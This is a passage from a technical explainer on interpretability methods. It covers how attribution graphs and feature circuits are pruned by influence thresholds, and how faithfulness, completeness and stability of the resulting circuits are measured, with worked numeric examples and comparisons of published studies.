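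If the node step has already removed *b*, only the edges *e* → *a*, *a* → *c* and *c* → output remain. Each is now the only input to its target, so all three have a scaled weight of 1 and a score of 1, and the 98% rule keeps them all. After rescaling, *a* counts as the only source of input to *c*, although it supplied three quarters of that input before pruning. The 98% is therefore a share of the influence that remains after the node step. A separate measure, the completeness score, counts the removed inputs as unexplained.

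The edge step is easier to see on the full graph, with the node step skipped:

| Edge | Scaled weight | Influence of target | Score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* → output | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 29% |
| *a* → *c* | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| *e* → *a* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 71% |
| *e* → *b* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 86% |
| *b* → *c* | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 93% |
| *b* → output | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100% |

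At 98%, all six edges remain. At 85%, only the first four remain, leaving *b* with an incoming edge but no outgoing one. A node's influence is split among its outgoing edges, so a node with many weak outputs can lose all of them while keeping its inputs. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to decide which parts of a model to edit when updating its knowledge, removes nodes left without outgoing edges after edge pruning.

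*SCAN* also applies its cumulative threshold separately to the sources of each target, so each target keeps its main sources even if it matters little to the output. The method of Ameisen and colleagues uses a single ranking, which can remove most of an unimportant node's inputs and keep more of the inputs to important nodes. The single ranking is more useful for explaining the output, while the per-target rule is more useful for finding what drives every node in the graph.

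A single ranking can also favour one kind of node over another. Mazur and colleagues work with an image-generation model with one stream of activations for the image and another for the text prompt, and they apply both thresholds to each stream separately. Pruning therefore keeps the text nodes that account for 80% of the text stream's influence, however small that stream's share of the total.

### How a share differs from a fixed cut-off

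Multiplying all the edge weights entering a node by 10 does not change any influence values, because the scaling step divides the factor out. The same 80% threshold can therefore apply to graphs whose effects have very different sizes.

Influence also includes a node's effects through other nodes. Feature *a* has no direct edge to the output, so a cut-off on direct edge weights would delete it, yet 60% of the backward walks pass through it. The indirect effects in SAE circuits also include these paths, but those effects are computed from gradients of an output measure. Influence needs only the direct edges already in the attribution graph.

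The size of the pruned graph depends on how evenly influence is spread across nodes. An 80% rule keeps 800 nodes if 1,000 nodes each hold 0.1% of the total influence, but only 50 if 50 nodes together hold 80%. A large pruned graph may therefore mean that the model spread the computation over many features, or that the dictionary split each concept into many similar features, and a researcher can't tell which from the node count alone.

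A graph that keeps 80% of the influence can keep less than 80% of the explanation. In the example, nodes *e*, *c* and *a* hold 86% of the total influence, but the only complete path through them has a strength of 0.6, so the graph no longer contains 40% of the backward walks. Under the pseudocode's rule, the remaining nodes hold 64% of the influence, but no complete path survives. The percentages differ because a path contributes its strength once for every node on it, so a graph can keep the most heavily used nodes and still lose one link from many paths. Ameisen and colleagues say only that their thresholds correspond "very roughly speaking" to the percentage of influence that pruning loses.

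The total of 2.8 is also the average number of steps in a backward walk, because 80% of the walks take three steps and 20% take two. In a graph with longer chains, the total is larger and each node on a chain holds a smaller share of it. Chain length depends partly on the type of transcoder. On the capital-city prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder per layer. An 80% cut therefore has to include more links in a per-layer graph to preserve the same explanation.

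### Absolute values and cancelling effects

The backward walk needs probabilities, which can't be negative, so it uses absolute values. The ranking therefore treats an inhibiting edge like an exciting edge of the same size. The sign is still available as a label on the original edge, but it doesn't affect what gets kept.

Feature *b* shows the consequence. Suppose that *c* passes on whatever it receives, so that its input of 4 becomes a contribution of 4 to the output. One unit of this comes from *b*. Feature *b* therefore adds 1 to the output through *c* and subtracts 1 directly, and its net effect is zero:

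| | *c* to output | *b* to output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With *b* | +4 | −1 | 3 |
| Without *b* | +3 | 0 | 3 |

A threshold on the net effect would always delete *b*. Its influence is 0.4, so a 90% cut by influence would keep it. Someone who wants a minimal account of this one output can ignore *b*, but it would probably interest someone who wants to know what the model computed, because it pushes in both directions and a small change elsewhere could stop the two effects from cancelling.

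Cancellation between different nodes causes more trouble. Suppose a target receives +10 from one feature, −9.9 from another and +1 from a third. The net input is 1.1, and the third feature's contribution equals 91% of it. After scaling, the first two have weights of 0.48 and 0.47, and the third has 0.05. The ranking therefore favours the two features that nearly cancel each other, and pruning may drop the third. A rule based on net effects would also have problems here, because removing either large feature alone would change the target drastically.

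Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the first example, this zeroes the inhibiting edge from *b* to the output, so feature *c* supplies all of the output's input. The influence of *b* falls from 0.4 to 0.25, all of which passes through *c*. The inhibiting edge's score is also zero, so edge pruning removes it at any setting below 100%. This version shows only which features supported the output, and it can't show a feature that only suppresses. It also doesn't help much in the second example, where the third feature's weight rises only from 0.05 to 0.09.

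### How much the default settings remove

With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically report about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though the reductions depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the edges are probably lost because nodes are removed. Removing 90% of the nodes removes about 99% of the pairs that an edge could connect, a 100-fold reduction. If the remaining nodes are about as densely connected as the rest, the 98% rule only has to reduce the number of edges by a further factor of about 5. In that case, roughly 80% of the edges between the remaining nodes carry just 2% of the total score.

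Mazur and colleagues applied the same thresholds to graphs from an image-generation model and removed much less, cutting the nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10. They merge a feature's appearances at different positions before pruning, so much of the repetition is already gone. The models and dictionaries also differ, so this comparison can't establish why the reduction was smaller, but it shows that thresholds of 80% and 98% don't determine how small a graph will be.

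Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret, and they call the choice arbitrary. The software from Hanna and colleagues lets users set both thresholds and adjust the filtering while they look at a graph. Its documentation gives 0.8 and 0.98 as defaults, but the worked example in the paper uses 0.8 and 0.95, so two graphs from "standard" pruning can have different edges. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the two thresholds and counts how often each edge survives.

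A researcher can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser transcoder, so that fewer features are active. In a review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on the small model GPT-2. They trained cross-layer transcoders with different levels of sparsity, pruned the graphs by different amounts, and measured what share of the influence on the output came from input tokens through features rather than from error nodes. For a given final size, moderately pruned graphs did better than unpruned or very heavily pruned ones. The researchers recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. For example, a final graph with 20 features per token would need 100 to 200 active features per token in training.

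This result is plausible because pruning can select the features that matter on a given prompt, while a sparsity penalty is applied during training, before the prompt is known. A transcoder that is too sparse also leaves more of the MLP's output in the error nodes, and no later step can turn those errors back into features.

### Testing influence against ablations

Influence is a property of the graph, so it could rank features in an order that has little to do with their effects in the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation. They compared these effects with the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence, using correlations between logarithms, which suit quantities that range over several orders of magnitude.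 Influence predicted the ablation effects best, followed by direct weight and then activation.

Many features in early layers affect the output mostly through features in later layers. Ranking by direct weight would put these early features too low, which supports counting indirect paths.

In a further experiment on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature and recorded the relative change in the activation of every downstream feature. They compared the size of each change with the ablated feature's influence on the downstream feature, which is the entry for that pair in *B*. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.72. At that value, one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

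The experiment's design guarantees some of this agreement. To ablate a feature, the researchers change its contribution to the MLP outputs over a short range of layers and hold those outputs at the changed values, so that nothing inside the range can react. They also keep the attention patterns frozen. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, under these conditions, a direct effect on a feature within the range is nearly certain to match the graph. The test is informative mainly about knock-on effects further downstream, where the model could respond in ways that the graph doesn't include. For example, features that were inactive on the original prompt might switch on and compensate.

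Because both experiments freeze attention patterns, they also don't measure effects that work by changing where the model attends. A feature that matters only in this way would have low influence and a small ablation effect, so the two measures would agree even though both understate its importance.

Both tests use absolute sizes, so they can't show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right. When effects cancel exactly, as they do for *b*, a feature has high influence but no ablation effect. Few points show this combination in the three prompts for which the paper plots the pairs of features, so exact cancellation seems to be uncommon between pairs, at least in those examples. The tests don't bear on the choice of 80%, since a good ranking doesn't determine where to cut it.

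### Features that choose between close alternatives

A feature can have little influence and still decide which of two likely words the model produces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested open Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because the profession is "accountant". The graphs contained features for the planned word, "accountant", but only a small proportion of the influence flowed through them. According to the paper, most of the influence probably flows through features that recognize the need for an article and make both "a" and "an" more likely.

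Even so, setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at predicting "an". On examples the models had got wrong, multiplying the features' activations by five drastically improved the predictions of "an". Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", the more common article.

Ranking features by their influence on one output's score can put a feature low even when it favors that output over an alternative. Suppose an article feature adds 2.0 to the scores of both "an" and "a", while a planning feature adds 0.3 to "an" and nothing to "a". With "an" as the output, the article feature gets 87% of the scaled weight and the planning feature gets 13%. If the output is instead the difference between the two scores, the article feature's direct edge becomes zero and the planning feature gets all of the weight.

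The software from Hanna and colleagues can build a graph for such a difference. This restores some of what the contrasting inputs provide in SAE circuits, and it is the better choice for explaining why the model preferred one word to another. The default graph shows more broadly where the scores of the likely words came from.

### Long prompts and capped graphs

The algorithm as described so far builds the whole graph and then throws most of it away. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph greedily instead:

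1. Find the incoming edges of the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far. Treat nodes whose own inputs are still unknown as if they were error nodes, so that paths end there.
3. Take the *k* most influential of these nodes and find their incoming edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a chosen number of explored nodes.

In the four-node example with *k* = 1, the output's edges give *c* an influence of 0.8 and *b* an influence of 0.2. Exploring *c* reveals *a*, with 0.6, and raises *b* to 0.4. Exploring *a* then reveals *e*. If the budget allows only two explored features, the process stops here, and *b* stays in the graph with its inputs unknown. The token *e* then gets an influence of 0.6 instead of 1.0, because the path from *e* through *b* is missing.

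Stopping early can only make the estimates too low, because exploring another node adds paths and never removes any. The error is largest for a node that acts through many weak intermediaries. Suppose 100 features each have an influence of 0.003, and one earlier feature supplies half of the input to each of them. The earlier feature's influence through them is 100 × 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 50 times the influence of any single intermediary. If the search stops before it reaches any of the 100, it misses all of these paths.

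*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a similar search, which recomputes influence at intervals, to apply its 7,500-feature cap. The paper justifies the cap on the grounds that it saves memory and that the remaining features are unlikely to matter. With this cap, finding a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. The package documentation also lists 7,500 as the default.

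With 100 active features per token, the cap affects only prompts longer than 75 tokens. With 235, the average for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, it would take effect after about 32 tokens. Once the cap takes effect, the 80% in the pruning step is a share of only the influence that the search found, so the same setting may keep a smaller part of the full graph on a long prompt than on a short one.

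## What a smaller graph loses: faithfulness against readability

A threshold sets the size of a graph, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining nodes explain. For SAE circuits, researchers measure this by disabling everything outside the circuit and running the model. For attribution graphs, they usually use the edges to calculate how much of each node's input the graph still accounts for. Both scores usually fall between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

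### Faithfulness and the complement test

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*M*) is the average output measure of the full model, and *m*(*C*) is the average when every node outside the circuit is held at its mean value for that token position. The baseline *m*(∅) is the average when all nodes are held at their means. It can differ from zero because the means still carry information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

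Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 2.5 higher than the incorrect one, the circuit alone scores it 1.9 higher, and the empty circuit scores it 0.5 higher. The faithfulness is (1.9 − 0.5) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.70. Without subtracting the empty circuit's 0.5 as a baseline, the ratio would be 1.9 / 2.5 = 0.76.

Faithfulness is not strictly a share. It exceeds 1 if the ablation removes mainly nodes that opposed the answer, as in the garden-path circuit that scored 3.48. It is negative if the circuit alone does worse than the baseline.

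The complement test applies the same formula to the model with the circuit's nodes held at their means and everything else intact. If *m* is then 0.9, the complement's faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.20. Marks and colleagues call this test "completeness", and the ideal result is 0.

The two results don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a model uses two features, A and B, and the circuit contains only A:

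| How the model uses A and B | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half of the preference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 |

A researcher needs both numbers. The circuit in the second row looks perfect until the complement test shows that it missed B. The circuit in the third row gets the ideal result on the complement test even though it can't do the task at all.

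### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate attribution graphs with two scores calculated from the graph itself. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the first, the completeness score, as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. It defines the second, the replacement score, as the fraction of the paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by strength, that pass only through features. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as errors.

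In the earlier example with token *e* and features *a*, *b* and *c*, suppose pruning removes *b*. The output still gets 0.8 of its input from *c*, and *c* gets 0.75 of its input from *a*. All of the input to *a* comes from *e*. The weights are 1 for the output, 0.8 for *c* and 0.6 for *a*, so the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.6} = \frac{2.0}{2.4} \approx 0.83$$

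The only complete path left has strength 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.60. In the random walk backwards from the output, the completeness score is the success rate of a single step, and the replacement score is the success rate of a whole walk. One missing link makes a walk fail, so the replacement score falls faster when paths are long.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two types of transcoder. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness scores for a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and separate per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. If each step succeeded independently at the rate given by the completeness score, walks of 2.3 and 3.7 steps would succeed about 60% and 40% of the time, close to the replacement scores. The match is partly luck, because the walk lengths come from a different prompt, the one about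 Copenhagen.

The same names can also refer to slightly different quantities. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, count a feature as explained only if the user has put it into a group. Leaving a feature ungrouped therefore lowers the score even if the feature is still in the graph.

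### Two different meanings of 0.70

A graph's completeness score does not determine its faithfulness, or vice versa. A completeness score of 0.70 means that the graph accounts for 70% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, whereas a faithfulness of 0.70 means that the model keeps 70% of its performance above the baseline when only the circuit varies with the input.

Suppose a feature switches on only when its total input exceeds 8. It receives 10, of which 7 comes from nodes in the graph. The graph accounts for 70% of the input, but if a researcher sets all the other nodes to zero, the input falls to 7 and the feature switches off. If the output depends on that feature, faithfulness falls to 0.

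Pruning can also remove most of a feature's absolute input without changing its activation. Suppose another feature receives +4 from nodes in the graph, and +3 and −3 from two nodes that pruning removed. The graph accounts for only 4 of the 10 units of absolute input, or 40%. But the two pruned nodes cancel out, so the total input is 4 with or without them and the feature's activation doesn't change.

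The completeness score is computed for one prompt with frozen attention patterns, while Marks and colleagues average faithfulness over a dataset and let the model recompute everything downstream of the ablated nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default pruning as typically "only reducing the behavior explained by 20%". That figure is a change in the completeness score, so it doesn't mean that the model would keep 80% of its performance without the pruned nodes.

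A third property, which Ameisen and colleagues call "mechanistic faithfulness", is whether the model with transcoders responds to disturbances in the same way as the original. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies grew over later layers. A graph could therefore have a completeness score of 1 and still describe steps that the original model doesn't take.

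### Fewer than 100 nodes, and a circuit that explains a fifth

Marks and colleagues measured how faithfulness changes with circuit size on four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They varied the node threshold to produce circuits of different sizes, then tested them on held-out sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Circuits built from neurons with the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of that performance.

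Features also did better than neurons on the complement test. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, while getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

However, the circuit that Marks and colleagues chose to label by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. With the earlier made-up values, the preference for the correct verb would drop from 2.5 in the full model to 0.92 in the circuit.

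These results are compatible. The statement about fewer than 100 nodes summarizes four sentence structures, and the 86-node circuit covers only one of them. If circuits of about 90 nodes had faithfulness 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.21 on the four structures, the average would still be 0.60. Faithfulness can also rise steeply as the threshold falls. The nodes above 0.1 have the largest individual effects, but they may depend on many weaker nodes to pass information along, so a circuit without those weaker nodes can contain the most important parts of the mechanism and still work badly alone.

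Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness starting at layer 2, which leaves the embeddings and layers 0 and 1 intact for every circuit. Features in those layers typically respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences may contain words that were absent from the sentences used to find the circuit. If the test also covered those layers, a circuit would score lower for lacking features for the new words.

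This choice makes the score easier to interpret as a test of grammar, but it also gives every circuit the early processing, whether or not the circuit includes it. Faithfulness measured from the first layer would probably be lower. Some of the 86 nodes, including the embedding features, also can't improve the score because they are in the early part of the model. If there were 40 of these, only the other 46 could affect the score.

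Error nodes complicate the comparison with neurons because each one is a whole vector, so a circuit with 100 nodes may hold far more information than 100 neurons. A six-token sentence has 19 × 6 = 114 error nodes, enough to fill a small circuit. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and also report results without these nodes. Removing the MLP and attention errors did moderate damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. This is probably because the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, so an error there contains information from many places.

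The complement test is less open to this objection. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance even when Marks and colleagues left all the error nodes in place. The error nodes therefore contribute to the circuit's performance, but they aren't sufficient without the features.

### The cost of each removed node

Ameisen and colleagues give scores at four pruning thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last two columns follow from their figures:

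| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness score | Nodes removed since the previous row | Score lost per 100 nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 99 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 82 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 28 | 0.43 |

Removing a node in the last step reduces faithfulness about ten times as much as removing one between the 0.95 and 0.9 thresholds. Some increase in the loss per node is inevitable because the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first. Removing the first 99 nodes loses little faithfulness and saves the reader a lot of work. Going from 137 nodes to 55 is a harder choice because it raises the unexplained share of the input from 17% to 30%.

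The table shows no obvious place to stop pruning, and it covers only one prompt. The right threshold depends on how the researcher will read the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a default threshold of 0.95, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. Few people would want to label that many by hand, but the method groups the features automatically.

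### The same circuit can score 87% or more than 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, object that a faithfulness score depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the circuit. They list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to substitute, and which token positions to ablate. The seven earlier studies they compare all used different combinations.

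Their main example is a published circuit in GPT-2 Small for naming the recipient in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The original study found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small variations:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
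| Substitute values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The original study specified its circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, yet the test that best matches this description gave one of the results furthest from the published 87%.

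The difference in the last row of the table comes from the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. The average can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

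They also argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Different ablations can therefore give different circuits without either being wrong. Setting a node to zero removes everything it carries, so the circuit must include the parts of the model that determine that a name comes next. Replacing the node's value with its average over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

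Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny model compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge if ablation sets the edge to zero, but not if ablation substitutes its value from another input. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model because an earlier study compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for their own type of ablation.

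These experiments used attention heads and MLPs as nodes, but feature circuits involve the same choices. The 0.21 for the 86-node circuit comes from averages over sentences that share one structure. It therefore measures how well the circuit selects between a singular and a plural verb, and provides little evidence about how the model predicts that a verb comes next.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

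One response is to standardize the test and stop judging a method by a single circuit. *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the ablation: every edge outside the circuit takes its value from a specified contrasting input. It then asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and computes two scores from the curve of faithfulness *f* against size *k*:

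$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The two metrics are separate because researchers had been using "faithfulness" to mean both good task performance and a close match to the model.

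Suppose one method's faithfulness is 0, 1 and 1 at sizes of 0%, 50% and 100%, and another's is 0, 1.4 and 1. The trapezoid rule, applied at these three sizes, gives the first method a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25, and the second a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.45. The second method's half-size circuit leaves out parts of the model that oppose the answer, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

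This removes the influence of a hand-picked threshold and makes the ablation consistent, but a different ablation would still define a different task. On the benchmark, circuits found with contrasting inputs beat those found with averages. This was expected, because the test also uses contrasting inputs. For the recipient task in GPT-2, one method's CMD was 0.03 with contrasting inputs and 0.29 with averages.

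The scores also barely reflect how well a method does on circuits small enough to read. The 86-node agreement circuit, for example, contains well under 1% of the available nodes. All sizes below 5% contribute only a twentieth of the area under the curve, while sizes between 50% and 100% contribute half. A method whose circuits recover nothing until every edge is present would get a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the benchmark's random circuits score 0.68–0.75. But a method whose circuits recover nothing below 5% and are excellent above it would get only about 0.05.

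### Choosing edges more carefully

In 2025, the organizers of a workshop on interpretability ran a competition on this benchmark. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team left the scoring of edges alone and tried to select them better. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested three changes:

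- They resampled the training prompts ten times and kept only edges whose scores were consistently positive or consistently negative. In the two cases they checked, 9.1% and 6.5% of edges changed sign between samples.
- They reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, then filled the remaining places by absolute score.
- They replaced the usual greedy search, which works backwards from the output and adds the best edges it needs at each step, with an optimization that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

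To see why the second change might help, suppose five edges have scores of +0.5, −0.4, −0.35, +0.3 and +0.2, and their effects add up. The full model's total is +0.25. The top three edges by absolute score total −0.25, so a circuit made of them would favour the wrong answer. If at least 60% of the circuit's edges must be positive, it keeps +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, which total +0.4. This is larger than the full model's total but has the right sign.

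The gains were small. With the combination of methods that Nikankin and colleagues chose for each measure, CMD and CPR each improved over the greedy search on four of six model-task pairs and got worse on two. A typical change in CMD was from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The best share of positive edges differed between tasks, and filtering out unstable edges sometimes did serious harm. On the recipient task in Qwen-2.5, filtering raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 on the validation data.

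The optimization found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance closely enough. If so, selecting edges more carefully can't make up for poor estimates. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the scores measure each edge separately, while building a circuit removes thousands at once.

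Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from four methods, including one that learns which edges to keep. On the private test data, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and left the average CMD at 0.03. A CPR of 1.83 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the correct answer almost twice as strongly as the full model, so they are good at the task but aren't accurate copies of the model.

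### Fixing the allowed loss first

All the methods so far choose a size or threshold and then measure what is lost. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the loss that a circuit may have on a task, normally at 0.15, and searches for the smallest circuit that achieves it. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

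The search attaches an on/off switch to every node. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the training data at every token position. Gao and colleagues train the switches by gradient descent to minimize a combination of the task loss and the circuit's size. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. Because the switches train together, the search can account for nodes that matter only in combination, unlike a threshold on individual effects.

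This procedure makes circuit size a result that researchers can compare across models. Gao and colleagues compared ordinary models with sparse models they had trained, in which almost all weights are zero. Across 20 simple tasks on Python code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller at the same loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right type of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges. In a complement test, ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance.

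The descriptions of these circuits were good enough to predict mistakes. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal should weaken in longer lists. The full model did fail on longer lists.

The nodes in these circuits are neurons and channels rather than dictionary features, and the approach needs specially trained models that are very inefficient to train and run. Researchers could apply the same search to SAE features in an ordinary model, but the smallest circuit that meets the target may then be too large to read. The search also selects circuits for task performance rather than similarity to the model, so it could find one that solves the task in a way the model normally doesn't.

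### Using a circuit that is readable but unfaithful

Some published diagrams are deliberately incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues often draw a small part of a pruned graph by hand. They don't score these drawings, because the diagrams omit necessary but "boring" features, such as those that detect an arithmetic problem. Instead, they test individual steps. Their diagram for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has separate routes for the size of the sum and its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, which supports the claim that the routes are separate, even though the features in the diagram aren't enough to compute the sum.

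The 86-node agreement circuit is similarly useful. Marks and colleagues found two routes in it. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases to move this information to the end of the clause. A faithfulness of 0.21 means these routes are far from a full account, but it isn't evidence that they don't exist.

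Marks and colleagues also put an incomplete circuit to practical use with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. They found a circuit for its decisions, inspected all 67 features by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero in the model and tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

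| Classifier | Accuracy for profession (%) | Accuracy for gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
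| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The second column shows how well the classifier's output matches gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them using labelled data, and better for the worst group. SHIFT wasn't feasible with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

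SHIFT doesn't require a faithful circuit. The researchers removed 55 of the circuit's features from the full model and never ran the remaining 12 alone. Everything outside the circuit continued to work, including any features for profession that the circuit had missed. The circuit only had to contain most of the features that carried gender, and their descriptions had to be clear enough for a person to recognize them.

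Missing features would matter more if the researchers had used the circuit to show that a classifier ignores gender. Many gender features with effects just below the threshold could together change the classifier's decisions, and none would appear among the circuit's 67 features. The evidence that SHIFT worked comes from the test on balanced data, which required labels that SHIFT does not use.

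## How far the graph depends on the thresholds chosen

Faithfulness and completeness scores measure how much a graph explains, not whether its particular nodes and edges would remain under another reasonable setting. In the earlier example where either feature A or feature B is enough for the task, a circuit with only A and one with only B are equally faithful but have no features in common. A graph can also be stable but explain little, if the same few edges remain at every setting and account for a fifth of the output. A researcher who claims that a feature is part of a mechanism therefore needs evidence about that feature as well as a good score for the whole graph.

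### Counting how often each edge survives

Parekh proposes a way to get such evidence in *CIRCUS*. The method starts from a single attribution graph and prunes it repeatedly:

1. Choose several settings, each consisting of a cumulative threshold for nodes and one for edges.
2. Prune the same full graph once under each setting.
3. Give each edge *e* a survival frequency *s*(*e*), the number of settings under which it survives divided by the number of settings.
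4. Call an edge core if it always survives, contingent if it survives at least half the settings but not all, and noise if it survives fewer than half.

The core edges form the consensus circuit. Pruning at several settings adds little compute because pruning is much faster than building the graph. Calling an edge "noise" overstates the result, which is only that most of the chosen settings were too strict to keep it.

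### Nested and crossed settings

A lower cumulative threshold is tighter because it keeps fewer nodes or edges. Each pair below gives the node threshold, then the edge threshold. Settings are nested if each one is tighter than the next on both thresholds, as in (0.6, 0.90), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.95, 0.995). They are crossed if some combine a tight node threshold with a loose edge threshold and others do the reverse, as in (0.6, 0.98), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.95, 0.90).

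In this made-up graph, an edge survives if both thresholds are at least as high as the values listed for it:

| Edge | Node threshold needed | Edge threshold needed | Survival, nested | Survival, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.85 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.97 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
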